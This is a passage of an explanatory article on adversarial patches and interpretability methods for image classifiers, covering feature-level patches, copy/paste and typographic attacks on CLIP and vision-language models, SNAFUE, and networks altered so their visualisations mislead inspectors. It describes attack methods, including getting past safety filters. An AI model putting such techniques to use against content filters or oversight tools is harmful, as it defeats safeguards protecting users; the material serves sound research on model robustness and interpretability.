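Nguyen and colleagues tested how much their pictures depended on the generator. They trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and an altered copy of each class. For the copies, they cut each image into quarters and shuffled the quarters for one network, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the images for the third. They then visualised the classes with the same generator, which had learned from ordinary photographs. The pictures for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out details, while those for the ordinary classes often looked normal.

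This is good evidence that such pictures can reflect what a network has learned even when the generator learned something different. However, all three networks had the same design, CaffeNet, and the generator had been trained to reconstruct images from CaffeNet's internal features. When Nguyen and colleagues used this generator to visualise GoogLeNet and ResNet50, the pictures were less clear. They suggest this may be because those networks differ in design from CaffeNet, or because gradients pass less well through deeper networks. An unclear picture may therefore result from a poor match between the generator and the network.

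A clear picture doesn't indicate a strong response either. Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between how recognisable a picture was and how strongly it excited a neuron. They also chose their settings to give the best-looking pictures. That is reasonable if the aim is a readable picture, but it means readability can't be used to check accuracy.

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's quality limits their method. They also found that patches are generally less successful, take longer to make and need more screening when they have to meet several demands at once, such as working in any scene while staying disguised.

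### A crane with the colours of a pufferfish

It can be hard to judge whether a patch is disguised. One patch made by Casper and colleagues targets the class "pufferfish" but clearly depicts a crane, and ResNet50 also classifies it as a crane when it fills the frame. Yet its patterns and colours resemble a pufferfish's. The researchers suggest that when the patch shrinks, the finer crane-like details may fade and the pufferfish-like colouring may become more prominent. If so, the patch works partly by looking like its target, and they accept that to that extent it is not disguised and arguably not adversarial.

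They also point out that people see a pufferfish in the picture much more easily after being told to look for one. This applies to patches in general. Someone who knows that the target is "pufferfish" may find spots and spines in a pattern that others would describe quite differently, so it would be better to collect descriptions from people who don't know the target.

Casper and colleagues used classifiers in place of human judges. They used ResNet50 to determine whether a disguise had succeeded. To estimate how realistic a patch would look to a person, they used another network, Inception-v3, and measured its confidence in the patch's disguise class. By this measure, the most realistic patches came from the full method and the version without the discriminator penalty.

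A patch optimised to make one ImageNet classifier output "crane" may contain fine patterns that also make Inception-v3 output "crane", even if they mean nothing to a person. The adversarially trained networks used for the penalties reduce this risk because they respond less to such patterns, but they can't replace people's descriptions.

### Patches that look like flowers

Doan, Xue and colleagues asked people about their patches in *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems* (2021). They wanted to make attacks that look harmless. They trained a GAN on 945 photographs of flowers to turn any list of 128 numbers into a picture of a flower. They then adjusted those numbers in small gradient steps until the flower made a classifier output the target class, starting again from new random numbers if the patch didn't work well enough.

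This restricts the patch far more than the method of Casper and colleagues does. They change the generator's internal state, so they can produce pictures that no input to the generator would. For comparison, setting every pixel of a square patch 56 pixels wide means choosing 9,408 numbers.

Doan and colleagues still found four effective patches among the flowers, using only 100 photographs. The targets were "custard apple", "artichoke", "pineapple" and "conch", and each patch made a classifier output its target class for 94% to 95% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. The patches were fairly large, covering 10% to 20% of the image in these experiments.

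In a survey, 250 people judged the flower patches natural in 90% of their votes, compared with 12% for Brown and colleagues' patches and 0.4% for patches made with the LaVAN method. In a second survey, the flower patches scored 89.6% and photographs of real flowers scored 97.2%.

As a control, Doan and colleagues pasted 256 randomly chosen real flowers into photographs, each covering about 20% of the image. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the classifier's error rate rose from 21.1% to 30.5%, counting all wrong answers, not just those naming a particular target class. The word "flower" describes both the patches that work and the real flowers that don't, so the classifier must be responding to something more specific, perhaps an arrangement of petals that resembles the scales of an artichoke, or a pattern nobody would notice. People can therefore recognize immediately what a patch shows without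 knowing which feature affects the classifier.

A patch can also look harmless without being readable. Dutta and Zhang designed a circular patch to be almost invisible, so it contains nothing for a person to describe. It still succeeded 99.2% of the time while covering 11% of the image.

*Adversarial Doodles* (2023) limits the optimiser to strokes that a person can copy by hand, and it uses no generator. Hand copies are never exact, so a doodle that still works after copying can't depend on the precise value of each pixel. The strokes are also simple enough that a person can describe in words how their shape relates to the classifier's answer. However, line drawings are poorly suited to showing textures, such as fur, that a classifier may depend on.

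### Diffusion models

Most recent work on realistic images uses diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in many small steps until a picture appears. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes them as the standard choice because they produce high-quality pictures without the instability that often affects GAN training.

Attackers soon used diffusion models to make patches. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) claims to be the first to do so against object detectors, and reports more natural patches with "acceptable" attack performance. *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023) also reports more natural patches, with competitive performance in digital and physical tests. *BadPatch* (2024) lets the attacker choose the patch's style. According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across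 Modalities* (2026), *BadPatch* does this by working back from an existing picture to the diffusion model's internal representation and altering only part of it.

The survey's section on patches lists only methods that target object detectors. Claudel and colleagues use the same kind of generator against face recognition and systems that match pictures of the same person. Their pixel-level patches had a harsh texture that was hard to print, so they instead changed the compressed internal representation of a pretrained diffusion model, without changing the decoder that turns this representation into pixels.

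These patches are less useful for studying what a classifier has learned about a class. A patch that only has to make a detector miss a person, for example, has no target class, so it can't show what the network associates with one. But researchers have shown that a diffusion model can replace the GAN, and a better generator should let patches depict more kinds of things.

Researchers who do use diffusion models to study classifiers mostly change whole images. A common method is classifier guidance, in which the classifier's gradient shifts each step of the denoising:

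$$\mu = \mu_\theta(x_t) + s \, \Sigma_\theta(x_t) \, \nabla_{x_t} \log P_{\hat{y}}(x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy picture, $\mu_\theta$ is the diffusion model's own estimate of a slightly cleaner one, and $\Sigma_\theta$ describes how uncertain that estimate is. The number $s$ sets how strongly the classifier influences the picture. If $s$ is zero, the picture comes entirely from the diffusion model. Even with a larger $s$, part of the picture still comes from the diffusion model, so the problem of separating its contribution from the classifier's remains.

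Sometimes a third network contributes too. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Väth, Frühwald and colleagues, 2023) evaluates a method that changes a photograph until the classifier gives another answer. The gradients of ordinary classifiers are noisy, so the method replaces them with gradients from an adversarially trained network, adjusted to stay within 30 degrees of the classifier's own. The finished picture may therefore show features of the adversarially trained network that the classifier under study barely uses.

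*DiG-IN* (2023) removes the need for this extra network. People rated its pictures as more realistic than the earlier method's and as better at showing the features of the target class. These ratings show that people can recognise the target in the picture, but not that the classifier relied on the same features. According to *Looking in the mirror* (2025), unfaithfulness is still a common problem with generated explanations of this type, meaning that they don't match how the classifier actually makes its decisions.

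The most recent methods may add the target class's features on purpose. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) reviews several methods that make natural-looking adversarial images, including *NatADiff* (2025). *NatADiff* builds on the observation that photographs which classifiers get wrong often contain features of the wrong class, and it steers its diffusion model towards pictures that combine the true class and the target. The resulting attacks transfer well between networks. But because the method steers the pictures towards the target class, finding the target's features in them is not evidence about the classifier.

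Väth and colleagues used a network with random weights as a control. Five of the six trained networks assigned the changed photographs to the intended class 84% to 99% of the time, and the sixth did so 45% of the time, but the random network never did. A patch maker could likewise optimise patches against an untrained network and ask people to describe them. If people named specific objects as readily as they did for patches made on a trained network, the objects would probably be coming from the generator.

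## How can natural images test what a patch seems to show?

The bee-to-fly patch shows coloured circles, but the classifier may be responding to a pattern in it that people don't notice. To test this, a researcher can paste an ordinary photograph of something with coloured circles, such as a traffic light, into the same scenes. No optimiser has adjusted the photograph's pixels, so if the classifier still labels the scenes "fly", the optimised pattern isn't necessary for that label.

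Casper and colleagues define a copy/paste attack as pasting one natural image into another to cause an unexpected misclassification. They mention that people already do something similar outside the laboratory by inserting smaller pictures into pornographic images to get past automatic filters. Other researchers had made copy/paste attacks earlier, using various methods to choose which object to paste.

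### Baseballs and great white sharks

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, made a map of what a layer of GoogLeNet responds to. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through the network and recorded the layer's activity at one random position in each as a list of numbers. They then arranged the lists on a plane, with similar lists close together, divided the plane into squares and averaged the lists in each square. Finally, they used feature visualisation to make a small picture for each average.

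They also estimated how much each list of activity $h$ supports a class $c$:

$$h \cdot \nabla_h S_c$$

Carter and colleagues multiplied each number in the list by the rate at which the class's logit changes with it, then added up the results. By comparing these sums for two similar classes, they could see which pictures favoured one over the other.

On the map for "grey whale" and "great white shark", one picture on the shark's side looked like part of a baseball. The network seemed to respond the same way internally to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's answer to "great white shark". A bigger baseball changed it again, to "baseball".

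A pasted object, such as a baseball, has to be large enough to affect the classification but small enough that the network doesn't classify the image as a baseball. This is less of a problem for an optimised patch, because the optimiser can strengthen the useful feature without adding the rest of the object.

Carter and colleagues found two more examples in the same way. A response to something round and metallic favoured "scuba diver" over "snorkel" and also strongly supported "steam locomotive". They think the network uses this response to recognise air tanks. Noodles favoured "wok" over "frying pan", but pasting them into a photograph of a frying pan had a weaker effect. This was expected, because the noodles were closer to the middle of the map, where neither class has much of an advantage.

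Carter and colleagues tested ten pasted pictures on 1,000 training images of the relevant class. The network's answer changed to the target class in about two cases out of five, or one in two when they chose the best corner and size for each image. They also pasted in random noise for comparison, because covering part of a whale might be enough to change the answer. They acknowledge that optimised patches work much more reliably, that many comparisons between classes yield no attack, and that they tested only one network.

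### Descriptions of single neurons

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) described a network's neurons using logical combinations of concepts, chosen to match when each neuron is active. Suppose a neuron responds to "wheels or clock faces" and has a large weight for the class "bicycle". Pasting a clock into a picture should then make the network more likely to answer "bicycle". Mu and Andreas found that many neurons respond to one coherent concept, while others respond to several unrelated things. They used their descriptions to design copy/paste attacks that changed a network's answers in predictable ways.

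Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, replaced the fixed list of concepts with free text. For one neuron, a person wrote "red-orange text and objects", and their method, MILAN, produced "Red colored object with text". *CoSy* (2024) explains how MILAN chooses a description $s$ for the image regions $M$ that excite a neuron. It looks for the highest value of

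$$\log p(s \mid M) - \lambda \log p(s)$$

where $p(s \mid M)$ is the probability of the description given those regions, $p(s)$ is its probability in general, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. A captioning network trained on people's descriptions estimates the first probability, and a language model estimates the second.

The second term penalises descriptions that would fit almost anything. Suppose "objects" has a probability of 0.10 for these regions and 0.08 in general, while "red stitching" has probabilities of 0.02 and 0.0001. With $\lambda = 1$, "objects" scores 0.2 and "red stitching" scores 5.3, so MILAN selects "red stitching", even though "objects" is more probable for these regions.

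You can't tell from a neuron's description which scenes a copy/paste attack will work in. Hernandez and colleagues developed each of their attacks on a single source image. According to Casper and colleagues, a patch optimised for a chosen pair of classes can guide a search for objects that make the network confuse one class with the other, but neuron descriptions can't.

### When the pasted object is a word

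The best-known attacks of this kind paste written words into a picture. They work on CLIP, an OpenAI network trained to match images with text. To use it as a classifier, researchers give it a list of class names and take the one that best matches the image. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) found that some of its neurons respond both to a thing and to writing related to it. When they put the word "iPod" on a picture of a meerkat eight times, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. According to the news site The Decoder, CLIP also classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod, and a poodle as a piggy bank when the picture included dollar signs.

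We can be fairly sure that the network is responding to the word in these attacks. Handwriting varies a lot, so a handwritten note is unlikely to contain the exact fine pattern that an optimiser would need. If the network is responding to the word, changing the word should also change the answer, and it does. With the word "pizza" in the picture, CLIP classified a dog as a pizza.

The result doesn't show that CLIP fails to register the apple, since the classifier had to choose a single answer.

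Newer models still have this weakness. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark in which written words lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26%. *Dyslexify* (2025) lists other uses of such attacks, including getting past safety filters.

Researchers have also tested the explanation by intervening inside the network. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, looked for the attention heads (units within a self-attention layer) that carry information about text. Suppressing these heads improved classification of the attacked pictures by up to 46.9% and reduced accuracy on general image tasks by no more than 1%. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports substantial improvements from a similar intervention. If the words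 had caused errors only by covering part of the object, suppressing CLIP's response to text shouldn't have helped so much.

### The bee and the traffic light

Casper and colleagues used patches to choose a natural object to paste into photographs. They optimised feature-level patches to make ResNet50 classify photographs of bees as flies, without the penalties used to disguise patches, and looked for anything in the patches that resembled a natural object. Coloured circles in the patches suggested a traffic light. ResNet50 originally classified one photograph of a bee as "bee" with 55% confidence. After they pasted in a picture of a traffic light, it classified the photograph as "fly" with 97% confidence.

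Few people would have thought of trying a traffic light without seeing the patches. The result shows that an ordinary picture can have the effect that the patches suggested. However, the photograph's classification was fairly easy to change because ResNet50 already had low confidence in it.

The published examples don't show how often the attack works. Casper and colleagues allowed themselves up to ten natural pictures for each attack and pasted the chosen picture into 50 photographs of the source class. They showed the six photographs in which the target-class confidence rose most, and gave average confidences for those six only. A picture that worked in only six of the 50 photographs could have produced the same examples.

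A success is weaker evidence for a reading of a patch when the researcher has tried many pictures. Suppose, as an invented example, that a reading is equally likely to be right or wrong, and that a natural picture of the named object has a 30% chance of working if the reading is right and a 3% chance if it is wrong. If the researcher tries one picture and it works, the probability that the reading is right rises from 50% to 91%. If the researcher tries ten and at least one works, the probability rises only to 79%, because a wrong reading would produce at least one success 26% of the time.

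A single failure would be much weaker evidence, lowering the probability from 50% to 42%. Ten failures would lower it to about 4% if the attempts were independent. They may not be, because every natural picture of the object might show the feature too weakly, and then all ten would fail even if the reading was right.

Casper and colleagues also made patches for the same target class, "fly", using photographs of traffic lights as the scenes. These patches looked different from the ones optimised on bees, which confirms that what appears in a patch depends on the scenes. The traffic-light patches gave the researchers the idea of pasting in a bee, but the natural pictures did not produce a successful targeted attack.

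### Would a picture of the class have been enough?

A patch is only worth making if a simpler method wouldn't have suggested the same object. Casper and colleagues therefore made six ordinary visualisations of each class in the same pairs. They found little in the "fly" pictures that resembled a traffic light.

The same problem arose with elephants. Adversarial patches had suggested that a blue object could make ResNet50 classify an Indian elephant as an African elephant, and a copy/paste attack confirmed it. But the visualisations of African elephants contained no more blue than those of Indian elephants.

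Casper and colleagues think the patches did better because they were optimised on photographs of the source class. A visualisation of "fly" shows features that flies have in general, many of which bees share. Optimising a patch on photographs of bees instead favours features that distinguish flies from bees.

If this is what happens, the traffic light in the bee attack might work mostly by lowering the "bee" logit, leaving "fly" with the highest. The attack therefore doesn't necessarily show that the network associates traffic lights with flies. Anyone with access to the network could check by recording both logits before and after pasting in the traffic light, or by pasting it into photographs of other insects.

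The comparison was also informal. The researchers judged the visualisations themselves, already knowing they were looking for traffic lights and blue objects. They based the comparison on the work of Carter and colleagues but used a simpler method that, unlike an activation atlas, doesn't pick out the differences between two classes. An atlas might have done better, since one had already helped reveal that a classifier linked sharks with baseballs.

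### An automatic search through natural images

A person who looks for objects in patches may miss things or see what they expect. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, removed this step. Their method, Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings (SNAFUE), uses the patches to search a large collection of photographs. For a source class and a target class, it works as follows:

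1. Optimise 30 feature-level patches to make the network classify any image of the source class as the target class, and keep the ten that work best.
2. Run each of these patches through the network by itself, and record the numbers in the layer just before the class scores. Do the same for every natural picture in the collection.
3. Compare each natural picture's list of numbers with those of the ten patches. Discard any picture for which the network ranks the target class among its top ten answers, and keep the 300 that are most similar to any of the patches.
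4. Paste these 300 pictures into 50 photographs of the source class at random positions, and keep the ten that raise the target-class confidence most.

The paper gives the size of the collection as 265,457 pictures, although the sources it lists add up to 245,457. Most of the pictures come from ImageNet, a smaller version of it, and two collections of labelled surfaces and objects. Pasting every picture into all 50 photographs would take about 13 million runs of the network for each pair of classes. SNAFUE takes 15,000, and it can reuse the lists of numbers for the natural pictures for every pair.

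The third step measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}$$

This similarity measure compares the mixture of features, not their strength. If a patch produces the values (10, 20, 0) and a photograph produces (1, 2, 0), their similarity is 1, the highest possible value, although the patch's response is ten times as strong. SNAFUE can therefore select photographs whose features are right but too weak to change the classifier's answer, which is one reason it has to test the 300 candidates by pasting them into images.

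Before making the comparison, SNAFUE reduces the influence of features that vary a lot between the ten patches. If feature $j$ has a mean of $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_j$ over the patches, its weight is

$$w_j = \max\left(0, \; 1 - \frac{\sigma_j}{\mu_j}\right)$$

A feature with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.4 gets a weight of 0.9, while one with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3 gets no weight. The search therefore concentrates on features the patches share, which are more likely to explain why they work than features that appear in only one or two. Casper and colleagues also multiply each patch's list by a number based on how well the patch worked. As they describe it, the only effect this step can have is to exclude the least successful patch, because multiplying a whole list by a positive number doesn't change the angle.

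### Results for similar classes

Casper and colleagues first used SNAFUE to reproduce the nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that they knew of, three each from Carter, Hernandez and their own earlier work. It found natural pictures that worked for all nine, and in most cases the pictures showed features similar to the original ones. They tested a ResNet18, while the earlier attacks had used other networks, including GoogLeNet and ResNet50, so some of these associations probably come from the ImageNet photographs rather than the design of one network.

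They then extended the search to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each class, they took the five wrong classes to which the network gave the most probability, and found ten natural pictures for each pair. They counted a success only if the network predicted the target class after a picture was pasted in. From the success rate, they subtracted the share of photographs that the network already misclassified as the target class without a pasted picture.

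| Pasted pictures | Number tested | Share that worked at least half the time |
|---|---|---|
| All SNAFUE pictures, similar classes | 50,000 | 6.9% |
| The best SNAFUE picture for each pair | 5,000 | 19.3% |
| Pieces of real target-class photographs | not given | 10.4% |

The paper prints 19.5% for the best pictures, but it also gives the count as 963 out of 5,000, which is 19.3%.

The most useful comparison is with pieces of target-class photographs, which Casper and colleagues cut from the centre and screened in the same proportion as the SNAFUE pictures. Although SNAFUE had discarded any picture that the network associated closely with the target class, its pictures succeeded about two-thirds as often as these pieces, which is a high rate for pictures of something else.

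The same figure shows that a natural object may work less than half the time when pasted in and still contain a feature that the network uses. A network must use features of a class to recognise it, yet about nine out of ten pieces of real photographs of the target class worked less than half the time.

These rates also depend on conditions that favour the attack. The pasted pictures covered about 15% of the image, more than twice the area of the patches in the earlier experiments on ResNet50. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, and Casper and colleagues apparently used the same 50 to choose the pictures and to calculate their success rates. Some of the chosen pictures may therefore have worked better on those photographs than they would on others.

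They also report that in all but one of the 5,000 pairs, at least one picture changed at least one photograph to the target class. This is much weaker evidence, because testing ten pictures on 50 photographs gives 500 chances for a single success, and the network already tends to confuse the two classes. They don't report how often randomly chosen pictures would have done the same.

### Results for dissimilar classes

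SNAFUE did much worse when the classes had little in common. Casper and colleagues chose ten classes of clothing and ten related to traffic, such as "trench coat" and "fire engine", because they were interested in how a vehicle's vision system might miss a pedestrian. The patches usually worked on more than half of the clothing photographs, but only one of the 1,000 natural pictures that SNAFUE chose worked on that many. A little over half of the natural pictures worked on at least one photograph, and 87 of the 100 class pairs had at least one picture that did.

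The patches therefore did something their closest natural matches could not. They may have relied on a hidden pattern that no photograph contains, or shown a natural feature at an unnatural strength. The collection may also have lacked the right picture, or the search may have missed it.

When a natural picture has less effect than the patch, one way to find out why would be to paste in several copies of the picture, or a larger version of it. If the target logit keeps rising as the feature covers more of the image, the picture probably contains the right feature at too low a strength. If the logit doesn't rise at all, the patch probably works through something the picture lacks. The logit is more useful here than the predicted class because it can reveal an effect too small to change the classification.

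Casper and colleagues also varied how many natural pictures they tested and how many patches they made. Testing more pictures gave better results, but anything from 4 to 64 patches worked about equally well. They think the patches were mostly redundant, which means that SNAFUE needs less computation but may miss other weaknesses between the same two classes. Even so, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared nine methods on planted faults and found SNAFUE among the best.

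### Which part of the photograph matters?

When a copy/paste attack works, a person still has to decide what in the pasted picture was responsible. A picture of a traffic light shows coloured circles, but also a dark case and often some sky. The attack rules out the optimiser's pattern as the cause, but a photograph can still contain a fine texture that the network uses and people can't see.

SNAFUE helps with this because it finds ten pictures for each attack, and whatever they share is more likely to matter. For some pairs of classes, the common feature is obvious. Pictures of cats made the network classify envelopes as cartons, and pictures of young children made it classify tandem bicycles as tricycles. Casper and colleagues attribute these errors to biases in the training photographs, which probably show more children with tricycles. Other attacks seem to depend on visual resemblance.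 Black-and-white birds made the network predict "killer whale", and parallel lines made it predict "spatula". The researchers inferred these causes from the pictures, without checking the training photographs.

In other cases, the ten pictures don't show which feature is responsible. One attack made the network classify a redbone as a vizsla, another breed of brown dog. Several of the pictures showed brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds or green grass, and any of these could have been responsible. For damselflies and dragonflies, the pictures had no obvious common feature. Some pictures that made the network classify a hippopotamus as an Indian elephant were photographs of African elephants, which the filter for the target class had failed to remove.

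What people name also depends on how closely they look. Casper and colleagues used BLIP, a captioning network, to describe each picture, and then had ChatGPT summarise the ten captions. The summaries correctly identified the cats and the children, but they described the black-and-white birds only as birds and a set of red and orange cars only as vehicles. For the parallel lines, ChatGPT's summary identified no common theme. Colour and pattern seemed to be what mattered in these attacks, so a researcher who relied on the summaries would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Both models date from 2022, and newer ones might give better descriptions.

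More controlled pictures can narrow the possibilities. If black-and-white birds work because of their colouring, other black-and-white objects should work too, and brown birds should not. Tests like this occasionally occur in nature. The mimic octopus copies the banded pattern of a sea snake but not its shape, and in an example from Casper and colleagues, ResNet50 classified a photograph of one as a sea snake. For that photograph, the classification evidently did not require the snake's exact shape.

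## How do patches differ from explanations built on natural features?

Casper and colleagues saw coloured circles in a patch, then looked for a photograph of a traffic light. Many other methods start with photographs. A natural feature explanation describes a classifier's behaviour using real images, regions of them, or named concepts that people have found in them. Four kinds of natural feature explanation are common.

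The simplest method based on natural features is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and pick out the ones that most excite a chosen unit, which is one neuron or the responses of one filter across the image. Saliency maps show how much each region of a photograph contributed to an answer. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) makes such a map by weighting the responses of a late layer's filters by each filter's effect on a class score, then adding them up at each location. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) scores how well each unit's activity matches labelled objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours in a large set of images. The concept activation vector, from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), is a direction in a layer's activity that separates examples of a concept, such as shiny metal, from other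 images.

Researchers use a concept activation vector, which is a direction in a layer's activity, to estimate how much a class score changes when the activity moves in that direction. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a version that averages this estimate over all the images the network assigns to the class. A statistical test then checks whether the concept gives a different result from random images.

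### Five points of comparison

The table compares these methods with patches. "Data distribution" means the range of pictures from which the network's training photographs come.

| Explanation | Inside the data distribution? | What it shows | Can it reveal features absent from the dataset? | Role of the surrounding scene | Ease of naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial patch | Usually not | What is enough to produce an answer | Yes | Depends on the scenes used in optimisation | Often hard for pixel-level patches, easier for feature-level ones |
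| Most exciting dataset images | Yes | What normally accompanies a strong response | No | Feature and scene appear together | Usually easy, but several names may fit |
| Grad-CAM map | Yes, for an ordinary photograph | Roughly where the evidence for an answer lies | Only if someone supplies an image containing them | Specific to one photograph | Gives a location without a name |
| Network dissection | Yes | Which labelled concept a unit normally responds to | No | Averaged over many scenes | Supplies a name from a fixed list |
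| Concept activation vector | Yes | Whether a class score rises with a chosen concept | Only if someone supplies examples | Averaged over images of a class | The researcher chooses the name |

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski et al., 2021) gives the example of dog eyes, which usually appear on dog faces in natural images. Photographs that excite a unit may therefore not show whether it responds to the eye or the whole face. An optimiser can create a synthetic image of an eye without a face, which should make it easier to isolate the feature that excites the unit.

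An optimiser can also find responses that nobody suspected. Suppose a classifier outputs "toaster" whenever a certain purple zigzag appears, but no photograph in the collection contains one. Searching the photographs can't reveal this, and network dissection has no label for the zigzag. Researchers could reveal the response with a concept activation vector, since they can define new concepts after training by collecting examples, but they would first have to think of purple zigzags.

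*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also groups explanations by whether they cover a single prediction, a class or the whole model. A Grad-CAM map covers one prediction, while a universal patch covers one class across many scenes, but only for that particular pattern.

### Chrome, slots and heating wires

The most important of the five differences is between what can produce an answer and what normally does. Suppose that, in a typical photograph of a toaster, chrome adds 5 to a hypothetical classifier's "toaster" logit and the slots add 4, while the strongest rival, "microwave", has a logit of 6. "Toaster" wins by 9 to 6 but would lose if either feature were missing. If most toaster photographs are like this, chrome and slots usually decide the answer.

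A researcher now optimises a universal toaster patch for the same classifier. The patch shows an orange zigzag, like the glowing wires inside a toaster. It adds 15 to the "toaster" logit whether the image shows a kitchen or a beach, so the zigzag is clearly enough to make the classifier answer "toaster".

The classifier doesn't necessarily use heating wires to recognise toasters, because most photographs show toasters from outside and switched off. Where the wires are visible, they may fill only a few pixels and add only 0.2 to the toaster logit.

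The researcher couldn't have predicted the patch from the photographs. A toaster's chrome and slots may have to fill much of the image to determine the classifier's answer, while a patch has to work in a small area, so the optimiser may favour a pattern that is rare in photographs.

To connect the two findings, the researcher could remove the patch's feature from real photographs of the class. For example, they could photograph toasters with their wires glowing, then again from the same position when switched off. If the "toaster" logit falls, the classifier was using the glow. Losing any orange light might have some effect, so the researcher could also switch off an orange lamp beside the toaster as a comparison.

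If removing the glow doesn't lower the logit, the glow was unnecessary in those photographs, but the network might still use it when other evidence is missing. Suppose a layer passes on only the larger of two signals, 5 for chrome and 3 for wires. Removing the wires changes nothing, removing the chrome lowers the logit by 2, and removing both lowers it by 5. So the researcher would have to remove features together as well as separately.

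Most features can't be turned off directly, so researchers usually edit the photograph, often by covering part of it. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, describe two problems with this: a standard filler such as grey may not remove the feature completely or may affect other features, and the edited picture may fall outside the data distribution, where a network can behave unpredictably. Removing features with grey boxes can therefore have the same weakness as using a patch. Filling the gap with realistic content is better, but it requires an accurate model of what photographs look like.

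### Can people predict a network's responses?

People who interpret a patch usually want to predict how the classifier will respond to other pictures. Two of the human studies described here tested whether people can make such predictions from feature visualisations, but none tested this with patches.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran two laboratory experiments, with 10 and 23 participants. In each trial, a participant saw reference images for one unit of GoogLeNet and chose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. The reference images were either ImageNet photographs or visualisations made with the method of Olah and colleagues. In the main condition, participants saw nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly.

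Zimmermann and colleagues turned the task into a removal experiment. They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered. They placed the square where it lowered the unit's activity most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the unit more. The study included 323 people recruited online, and each saw only one type of reference image.

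The table shows the percentage of correct choices. Guessing would give 50%.

| Experiment | No reference images | Synthetic images | Natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | Near 50 | 82 | 92 |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment, same arrangement | – | 72 | 91 |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment, one reference image | – | 64 | 73 |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | 60 | 67 | 66–67 |

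Synthetic images helped participants in the laboratory experiments, but natural images helped more. In the first experiment, participants answered correctly about 3.7 seconds faster with natural images and were more confident. The result doesn't seem to depend on expertise, because people familiar with convolutional networks did no better than others. An unlucky choice of units doesn't seem to explain it either. Borowski and colleagues also tested units chosen for their readable visualisations, and participants did only slightly better on them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

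Natural reference images had an advantage because the photographs participants judged came from the same collection. Borowski and colleagues reply that these explanations are mostly meant for understanding responses to natural images. That is a good answer for someone who wants to know how a classifier handles photographs, but it is less relevant to someone looking for unusual patterns that could make the classifier fail.

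In the removal task, synthetic images had no clear advantage over natural ones, although their supposed strength is isolating the cause of a response. Both types improved accuracy only a little. Even without reference images, people could reach 63% accuracy by always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered. The two lead authors, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, so the participants' carelessness probably doesn't explain their low scores.

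Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the earlier task online and natural images again did better, so moving the study online doesn't explain the different results either. The removal task may have been harder. Its two pictures were copies of the same photograph with a different place covered in each, and accuracy tended to be higher when covering the two places had very different effects on the unit.

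These findings are only suggestive evidence about patches. Both studies used whole-image visualisations of units inside one network, while a patch targets a class score and has to work inside a scene. Neither study had people predict which object would make the network confuse two classes, which is what Casper and colleagues used patches for.

Participants tended to make better predictions when they saw images that excited a unit weakly alongside images that excited it strongly. Similarly, someone trying to interpret a toaster patch might benefit from seeing a second patch, optimised to make "toaster" as improbable as possible.

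### Visualisations that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested feature visualisations without human participants. They first altered a network so that a unit responded to feathers in photographs but its visualisation showed a donut. If $F$ is the activity of the original feather unit and $D$ that of a donut unit, the altered unit computes

$$A = \max(0, D - kE) + \max(0, F - k(1 - E))$$

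where $k$ is a large constant and $E$ is the output of a small added classifier, which gives 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images. For a photograph, subtracting $k$ pushes the first part below zero, so only the feather response remains. For a synthetic image, only the donut response remains. A visualisation starts from random noise, which the added classifier also recognises as synthetic, so the optimiser follows the donut unit from beginning to end.

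Geirhos and colleagues replaced every visualisation in the last layer of GoogLeNet this way. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Manipulating the visualisations in ResNet50 didn't require the added classifier. Visualisations usually excite units much more strongly than any photograph does, so an added component could stay inactive up to the highest level observed for natural images and determine the visualisation above that level. All 512 units in one layer then produced nearly the same picture, and accuracy on photographs didn't change.

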